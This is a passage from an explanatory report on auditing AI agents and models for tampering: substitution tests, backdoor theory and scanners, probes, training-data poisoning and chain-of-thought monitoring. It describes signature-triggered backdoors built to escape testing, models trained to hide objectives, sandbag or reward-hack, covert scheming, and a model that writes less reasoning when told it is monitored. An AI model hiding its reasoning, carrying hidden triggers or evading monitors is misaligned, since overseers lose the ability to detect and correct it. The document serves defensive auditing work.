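Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and counted only shifts with at least four stable days on either side. They found eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two others may have had a similar cause. For the remaining five, the test showed that something had changed, but outsiders could not tell whether the cause was an update, a fault or an intrusion.

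The method doesn't work on every endpoint. In a wider survey of 131 endpoints, 78 per cent had at least one border input. On two of them, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the examiner never saw the first token.

### Honest variation

Gao and colleagues assumed that the examiner and the provider use the same sampling settings. But providers choose their own temperature (the setting that controls randomness), penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. An honest provider can therefore fail a test that checks for one exact output distribution.

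Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, recalibrated two existing tests, including Gao and colleagues', so that neither would flag any of a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, neither recalibrated test had any power to detect a provider that answered 10 per cent of requests with another model.

Their own method needs a local copy of the claimed model. It measures how unlikely each returned answer is under that model, compared with an answer the model would typically write. It then finds the temperature at which the batch looks most typical, which accounts for most of the legitimate variation, and counts the answers that are still too unlikely by more than three standard deviations. The examiner sets the alarm threshold by running the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which gave thresholds of 5 to 8 such answers in 200.

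With 200 requests, Mei and colleagues detected substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings when 10 per cent of the answers came from a substitute model. They built these mixtures from real answers by the substitute models. On 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, served from its developer's own platform. On long answers, it detected this substitution no more than 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

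The calibration depends on knowing what honest providers do. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the legitimate configurations, their method flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27 per cent of audits on short answers. Another provider adds its own system prompt to every request, and the method flagged it in 79 per cent of audits on short answers and 99 per cent on long ones. That provider documents the practice, so an examiner could explain an alarm that would otherwise look like evidence of cheating.

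*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78 per cent of swapped models and only 8 per cent of cases with a small change in temperature. But the audit also flagged 61 per cent of cases in which the same model ran at a different reasoning effort.

### Baselines for agents

Every agent includes its operator's system prompt, so a test calibrated on the bare model is likely to flag the agent even when nobody has tampered with it. The baseline has to come from the agent itself, and it can include more than text. *AgentTrace* (2026) treats an agent's visible trace as a series of tool arguments, each with a success or an error. *AgentAssay* (2026) condenses each run into 14 numbers describing features such as tool use and the structure of the output. These numbers vary less between runs than the wording does. In the *AgentAssay* test, the strength of the evidence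 grows with the number of runs and with the square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many runs.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model inside a coding agent from its behaviour. The examiner runs the harness on their own machine, and only the model is remote. Six tasks, in three pairs, test whether the agent checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the written specification and the tests disagree. With 24 models and three harnesses, the method named the right model 91 to 99 per cent of the time. When the remote model could also be one with no stored reference, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on known and unknown models) fell to about 80 per cent.

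Wang and colleagues needed a separate set of references for each harness because the same model behaves differently in different harnesses. They call the result behavioural evidence, not attestation. Attestation or a cryptographic proof would establish more directly which model is running, but both require the provider's cooperation.

### What the baseline has to document

A usable baseline for the accounts department's agent includes the prompts, all the answers, the date, the sampling settings and the version of the harness. It also includes the state of the memory and the document store at the start of each test, because an agent that has since learned a supplier's new address will answer differently for a legitimate reason. The examiner checks any alarm against the history of authorised changes, as with a hash mismatch.

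Above all, someone has to vouch for the agent that produced the baseline, because a bad reference undermines this test just as it does a hash check. For an open model, an examiner can produce reference answers from the published weights. For a closed model, the examiner has little choice but to trust the provider about which model answered when the baseline was recorded. Comparing the API's later answers with that baseline can reveal later changes, but not a substitution made before the baseline.

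Even with a perfect baseline, matching outputs are weak evidence that an agent hasn't been tampered with, because the comparison covers only the prompts the examiner tried. If someone has planted a fake policy document, for example, and none of those prompts makes the agent retrieve it, the agent's answers won't change.

### Why sampling misses rare triggers

Suppose a fraction p of possible test inputs triggers the bad behaviour, and the examiner draws n inputs independently at random. The probability that none of them triggers it is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, an examiner who runs 100,000 tests will miss the behaviour about 90 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once, the examiner needs (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p tests when p is small.

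| Share of inputs that trigger the behaviour | Chance that 100,000 tests all miss | Tests for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | About 3 million |

Three million tests would cost around $2,300 at the highest price Mei and colleagues paid, about 15 cents for 200 answers, so running that many could be feasible. Testing an agent that takes twenty steps per task would cost far more, and a person or program would have to recognise the bad behaviour among three million results.

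A deliberately chosen trigger is much harder to find. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters. If one of them is the trigger, an examiner guessing at random would need over 600 billion attempts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the examiner's prompts never contain strings of that kind, no number of tests will find it.

If nobody has hidden a rare behaviour, an examiner can estimate its probability without waiting for it to occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability, however small, that each prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities grew predictably with the number of prompts, so they could forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) divides a rare event into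 stages and multiplies the probabilities of each stage given the one before. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each, for example, give a probability of one in a million. The method was applied to problems such as excessively long answers, on ten open models and two commercial ones.

Both approaches rely on near misses. A model that tends slightly towards dangerous advice on many prompts produces plenty of them, but a backdoor triggered only by one exact password may produce none.

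### Backdoors that provably escape testing

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can escape every practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

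They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A black-box examiner may query the model as often as an efficient algorithm can. A white-box examiner also gets the model's complete description, including the weights.

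The black-box theorem covers any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that there are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, called one-way functions, which nearly all cryptography depends on. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature, which it checks with a public key. A valid signature activates the backdoor, but the signature is practically always invalid, and then the output comes from the original model. Finding a trigger without the secret key amounts to forging a signature, so even an examiner who can query both the clean original and the altered model can't find an input on which they differ.

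A white-box examiner might notice this signature check, because the construction does nothing to hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second theorem for that examiner, but it covers only small networks with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and leaves untrained. The dishonest trainer instead draws weights that contain a secret pattern. In one version, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers also use to protect data against quantum computers. A version for another type of network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, a statistical problem. The proof holds even if the examiner also has the training data.

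#### How far the proofs reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof needs weights from a known random distribution, so that there is a definite "clean" pattern to imitate. Developers train every layer of a modern language model, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of the resulting weights. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether an examiner who can inspect such a model could detect a backdoor in it.

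Later work has extended the result, with conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if the honest developer also scrambles the finished model using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that remains far too slow for practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression and whose other layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. With stronger compression, the backdoored and honest models become so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart.

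Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor instead lets the trainer change any input a great deal while barely changing the output. They also report a flaw in the lattice version of the 2022 white-box construction that lets an outsider without the key find manipulated inputs at least as effective as the trainer's.

The black-box theorem is more relevant to agents. It concerns classifiers, but someone who controls a harness could use the same trick by having it check every incoming message for a valid signature and obey the sender if it finds one. Testers would be unlikely to discover this, however many queries they sent. The theorem only rules out detection through behaviour, so reading the harness code might still reveal the change, and comparing the code's hash with that of the approved version would reveal it if the change came after approval.

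These results prove that a careful attacker can build a well-hidden backdoor, but many attackers are less careful, so typical backdoors may be easier to find. The results don't apply to malfunctions, because a bug has no secret key protecting it. They also cover only the search for a backdoor before anyone has used it. Once someone has used it, an independent record may show both the strange input and what the agent did next.

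### What an alarm is worth

In the earlier invented example, one run in 1,000 involved tampering and more than nine in ten alarms were false. Suppose tampering is ten times rarer, at one session in 10,000, but a better detector flags 99 per cent of tampered sessions (its sensitivity) and still wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. In a million sessions, 100 involve tampering. The detector flags 99 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 clean sessions, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 per cent, are correct.

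In general, if π is the share of tampered sessions, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

When tampering is rare, the false-alarm rate f matters much more than the sensitivity s. In this example, raising s to 100 per cent would add one correct alarm, while cutting f to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of correct alarms to about 9 per cent.

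Mei and colleagues' measured rates illustrate the same point. On long answers from Gemma, a Google model, their method detected the main substitute model essentially every time, with a false-alarm rate of up to 6.9 per cent. On long answers from Qwen, an Alibaba model, it detected the main substitute only 69 per cent of the time, but with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.2 per cent. If one endpoint in 100 secretly substituted another model for 10 per cent of its answers, and every honest endpoint had the worst of these false-alarm rates, about 13 per cent of the Gemma alarms would be correct, compared with 78 per cent of the Qwen alarms.

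A second signal can help a lot. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, so a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Suppose also that the operator investigates only when both raise an alarm.

| Rule, per million sessions | Tampered sessions flagged | Clean sessions flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
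| Both signals, independent errors | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Both signals, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

Combining the two signals misses one more case. But almost all of the improvement disappears if they tend to be wrong about the same sessions, which can easily happen when both test the same text. Repeating a test doesn't provide independent evidence either. Mei and colleagues' method would flag the provider with the extra system prompt nearly every time an examiner ran it on long answers.

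*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of commercial models, combined Gao and colleagues' test with a separate method that identifies models by their answers to selected questions. Both raised doubts about what one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. Using two tests is better than using one, but both rely on replies from the same service, so an unusual system prompt could distort both results. A mail gateway's delivery list has different weaknesses, so an odd reply from the accounts agent, combined with a listed delivery that is missing from the agent's log, would be much stronger evidence than two odd replies.

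## What access to internals, reasoning and training data adds

Some limits of black-box testing remain no matter how good the tests are. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) conclude that close scrutiny also requires white-box access and the developer's own records. They survey earlier research and report no audit of their own, so their conclusion is best treated as a position to check against later experiments.

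### The argument for more than black-box access

The main reason Casper and colleagues give is that a model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so passing every test doesn't rule out a failure. A black-box examiner also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a provider runs its model behind a filter and the service starts refusing more requests, the replies don't show whether the model or the filter changed.

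An examiner who has the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a particular output. The examiner can then use the gradients to search for inputs that cause failures instead of trying inputs blindly. This works very well for images but less well for text, which changes by whole tokens, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box searches are competitive for text. The weights also let an examiner retrain a copy of the model to see whether a dormant ability resurfaces. The developer's records help the examiner choose which tests to run and trace a problem to a dataset or a decision.

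*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what black-box access can do, and calls it the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system actually behaves, work for any type of model, and carry less risk of leaks for the developer. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither denies that more access can reveal more, and how much more is an empirical question.

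### Searching for behaviour that somebody planted

One way to measure what this access adds is an auditing game, in which researchers train a flaw into a model and people who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) used a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score instead of doing the task the score is meant to measure. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

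The game shows that people can sometimes uncover a hidden objective, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. Teams also differ in skill and luck as well as in access, so four of them can't show what the access contributed. The same people can't play again because they now know the answer. In a later game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), the models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models, which supports Casper and colleagues' position.

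AuditBench makes the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in copies of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They trained each copy on either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained it not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total.

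The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most configurations it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
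| Raw text for the model to continue, without the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer had to begin with | 51.6% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and only lightly trained against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

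These results count against a simple reading of Casper and colleagues, that more access leads to more detection. But the successful text tools need more control over the input than a chat window offers, so a customer who rents an agent may not be able to use them. Their advantage was also largest for models trained on documents, and these models may just repeat their training text. For the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and strongly trained not to confess, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

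The white-box tools did poorly partly because of how the investigator used them. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. For a model that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, it found features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16, although two of the text tools reached 15. A better investigator might make better use of the evidence from inside the model.

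AuditBench also has no clean models, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate. Even a successful run may include nine wrong guesses, and with a real model nobody would know which guess was right. The honesty tool made this worse because it often led models to report faults they didn't have.

Access to internals seems more useful when the examiner also has an earlier copy of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who had an AI agent compare a model's activations from before and after retraining. The agent identified the subject of the retraining significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. This is a good reason to keep the approved weights as well as their hash, since the old copy may help show what a change does.

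### Scanning a model for a backdoor

An examiner with no earlier copy of the model has to look for signs of tampering in the suspect file alone. Ordinary malware scanners can catch a model file that runs harmful code when it loads, but Microsoft points out that a backdoor involves no such code.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. The scanner needs the model's files but no retraining, and it relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor.

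1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. A program looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and computes a weighted sum of three measurements. They capture how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question, how spread out its probabilities for the next token are, and how likely its normal answer remains. All three tend to be low for a real trigger.
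4. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest sums and compares the model's answers with and without each. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

In the main test, where the trigger made models repeat a fixed hostile phrase, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. When the trigger instead made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in 5 of 6. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

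Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasise that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. This is true of the search but less so of the final step, where they scored the fixed phrase by how similar the answers were to one another and the insecure code with a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that made an agent leak files would probably need a third kind of score. The researchers also acknowledge that their tests focus on fixed triggers, and that other backdoors may respond to a context instead.

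*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. All 512 used the same sampling settings, so the test did not cover the whole scanner. Still, the result suggests that memorised examples may be a poor way to find a backdoor whose trigger is a topic rather than a fixed string.

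Other scanners may raise more false alarms. In a small blind test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), one identified all three backdoored models but also rated all five clean ones as suspicious. An operator would have learned only that a model rated "suspicious" needed more work.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

A probe looks for evidence of a backdoor while the model is running. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, and a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple way to build one. The examiner prepares pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false statement, and records the activations at one layer of the model. The probe's direction is the difference between the two averages:

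u = (average activation on true prompts) − (average activation on false prompts)

For a new input with activation h, the score is u · h, the sum of the products of the matching entries of u and h. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this invented example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then u = (2, −1). An input with activation (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with activation (1, 3) scores −1. With a threshold of 3, the probe flags the first input but not the second.

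MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) applied this method to "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. The prompts used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes still scored above 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It also cautions that the result may not carry over to other model families.

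Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an examiner doesn't normally have. MacDiarmid and colleagues didn't need the trigger to build their probe, but the objection still applies to using it, because there may be nothing unusual to detect while the backdoor is inactive. An examiner checking a model before deployment would still have to come across the trigger, whereas an operator who runs the probe on live traffic can wait for an attacker to use the trigger.

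An examiner also needs examples of the bad behaviour to measure errors. Without them, the examiner can set a threshold that few clean inputs exceed, but can't tell how many triggered inputs fall below it. For many kinds of misconduct, nobody knows whether general pairs like these would give a useful direction.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that detection can work well when the examiner knows the trigger. The models it studied had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, so suppressing them might not disable the backdoor.

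Casper and colleagues hope that internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells users what they want to hear about politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than a set of balanced answers, although a simple classifier such as a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

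### What the training data shows

An examiner with access to the training data can look for the examples that planted a behaviour. These may be much easier to recognise than their effect on a model's billions of weights, but there may be very few of them, which would make them hard to find.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents a backdoor takes. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor made them produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount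 for a large model.

Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. If all the documents in the dataset were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one in 620,000 would be poisoned, and an examiner who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. A program that searched the whole dataset for gibberish would find them easily, but only because whoever wrote it knew what to look for.

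Finding poisoned documents in the training data would not prove that the model has a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, even though they contained the same kind of text as the sets of 250. Souly and colleagues also found, with a backdoor that switched the model's language, that further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. An examiner who finds poisoned documents therefore still has to test the model, but the documents make testing much easier because they contain the trigger.

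#### When the data looks harmless

Sometimes the text of the training data contains nothing suspicious. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except three-digit numbers and the punctuation between them. A "student" model trained on the remaining lists sometimes chooses cats when asked for its favourite animal.

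Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common technique that saves compute by training a small set of additional weights, and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent, not far above the 8.9 per cent measured before training. They conclude that this is an unreliable way to pass on a trait, so it is probably a lesser threat than ordinary poisoning.

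It is still a serious problem for inspection, because an examiner learns nothing from reading the numbers and almost nothing from a test with the wrong system prompt. A provenance record could help if it identifies the model that generated the numbers and includes the instructions that model received, since the examiner could then read the line about loving cats. Provenance records also help with poisoned documents. Once an examiner has found one, they can use the record to trace everything else that came from the same source, including documents that look normal.

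Tracing the provenance of an agent's data doesn't show whether the agent used it legitimately. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that follows information from an agent's memory into its later actions. An agent that recalls a deadline and emails its team performs the same sequence of operations as one that leaks data because of a poisoned memory. The two sequences differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignores by design.

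### Written reasoning as a partial window

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is easier to read than activations and often more informative than the final answer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the research organisations Redwood Research and METR examined the agents' actions. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the inquiry, wrote that it would have been much harder without transcripts of the reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

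The reasoning can also help to show whether a model concealed something on purpose, which a log of actions rarely does. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. Additional training reduced the rate of such actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent in the model o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. OpenAI acknowledges that these results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and that a model may behave better because it recognises a test.

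A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that when people ask language models to explain their decisions, the explanations often don't match what produced the answer. That evidence is from before 2024 and concerns explanations given on request, which differ somewhat from reasoning a model writes while working on a task. A model can't easily leave out written steps that it needs to solve a hard problem, but it may not need them on an easy one, and the text could then be incomplete or irrelevant. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents.

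#### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own measurements from September 2026 suggest that this was a fair description. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability than in earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". OpenAI measured it both under ordinary conditions and when it encouraged the model to avoid monitoring. The card calls the decrease "substantial", and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes it as finding significantly lower values than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

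A related test measured how far models can control what they write in their reasoning. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed instructions to change the text 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when the researchers told it that its reasoning was being monitored. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning, and the transcript contained only tool calls.

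OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do more than what it usually does. It also says it has seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside unrelated text. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the model also can't yet obscure its reasoning consistently on more complicated problems.

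OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags, according to Financial Express. This result is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from monitors that read the reasoning, a model that is harder to monitor would also trigger fewer of them.

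The trend may continue. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more work without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief scientist called the original news report about the technique "confused" but gave no details. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reports a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. He thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular sabotage attempts for now.

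An examiner should therefore give incriminating reasoning more weight than innocent reasoning. A plan in an agent's reasoning to send the customer list to a stranger is a strong lead, and the mail server's records can confirm whether the agent did it. Innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that nothing happened, and it becomes weaker as models get better at controlling what they write there. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns more generally that monitoring may not work well for agents whose decisions nobody can interpret. Records of an agent's actions don't have this particular weakness, because the mail server logs an email whether or not the agent wrote down a reason for sending it.

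### Access for auditors without public release

Developers may object to giving auditors this access because leaked weights would let competitors copy the model and criminals remove its safeguards, and because training data may contain trade secrets or personal information. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can have deep access without the developer publishing anything, and even without the weights leaving its servers.

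A developer can provide an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses on the model without being able to copy it. For example, an auditor could fit a probe and receive only its scores. Alternatively, the auditor can develop tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real model and data. Such interfaces are hard to design because some results that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

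Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's premises, where they can use the weights more freely. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear sites, with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and laws can require auditors to keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that such auditors need not be more likely to leak secrets than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

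For detecting tampering, this seems a reasonable substitute for public release. Microsoft's scanner needs a model's files, but it can run on the developer's machines, and so can a search of the training data. The public can't repeat the work, though, and has to rely on a few auditors, which is why Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods. The strength of a "no backdoor" finding depends on whether the auditor scanned the weights or sent a thousand prompts.

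The arrangement also needs a way to verify that customers are using the same model the auditors examined. Otherwise, a developer could give the auditors a clean copy and run a different one. The kind of attestation that Schnabl and colleagues built can provide this verification.

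## What developers disclose and what rules require

Unlike an auditor who works in a developer's secure room, most people who rely on an AI agent have no access agreement with its developer. They depend on what the developer chooses to publish and on the records that the law requires someone to keep.

### What developers publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates, then applied fixed criteria. An agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded tasks. It had to be publicly available to people without programming skills. It also needed either a large following or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several groups of leading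 AI companies. Of the 30 agents, 12 are chat assistants with tools, 5 mainly operate a browser or a device, and 13 are platforms for businesses to build their own agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers ran no experiments on the agents. They sent their drafts to the companies but received substantive comments on only four agents. Where they found nothing, they wrote "None found", which they distinguish from a confirmed "None". Because the Index relied on public sources, it may have missed logs that business customers receive under contract.

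Eight of the fields concern safety, and 135 of their 240 entries for the 30 agents are empty. Some of the missing information would help an examiner detect tampering, but some would make almost no difference.

| Item | Agents with public information, out of 30 | Value for detecting tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 | High, if the customer can keep them |
| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 | High for the websites that the agent visits |
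| Stable identifiers and network addresses | 7 | Some, although others can copy an identifier |
| Sandboxing, which confines the agent to set limits | 9 | Some, because an attempt to cross a limit is a warning |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 | Low without the exact version, prompts and answers |
| Third-party testing | 3 | Low, unless the tester recorded which version it tested |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 | Low, since it concerns weaknesses more than actual changes |
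| A default notice that the agent is an AI | At most 9 | None |

Staufer and colleagues documented third-party testing for 3 of 30 agents and found no information for 23, which leaves 4 unexplained.

Action traces are the closest thing in the Index to logs for users. Another 6 agents show only a summary of their reasoning, without detailed tool calls. For many of the business platforms, public documents don't show whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Even when a detailed trace appears on screen, the customer may not be able to export and store it. The harness also normally writes the trace.

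ChatGPT Agent signs each web request it sends, so if a customer later disputes an order, the website can check its own log to see whether the request came from that service. Six other agents send requests that look like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet browser because it didn't identify itself as an agent. A signature doesn't show that the agent hadn't been tampered with, though, since a hijacked ChatGPT Agent would sign its requests too.

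A safety score describes the version the developer tested. A buyer can use it to help choose an agent, but not to tell whether somebody has since altered the buyer's copy. Publishing more test results would therefore improve a developer's standing in the Index but would do little to help detect tampering.

None of the Index's 45 fields covers how long a developer keeps logs, who could edit them or whether tool definitions have version numbers, all of which matter for detecting tampering. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but even its entry doesn't show whether a customer could prove what the agent did last month.

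Nearly all of the 30 agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so an operator also needs information from the companies that make the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and colleagues, December 2025) scored model developers out of 100. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, though some of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. Training data matters most for detecting tampering, because an examiner needs to know where the data came from to trace poisoned documents.

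### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires several kinds of records for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides responsibility for them between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it.

| Article | Duty | Limit for detecting tampering |
|---|---|---|
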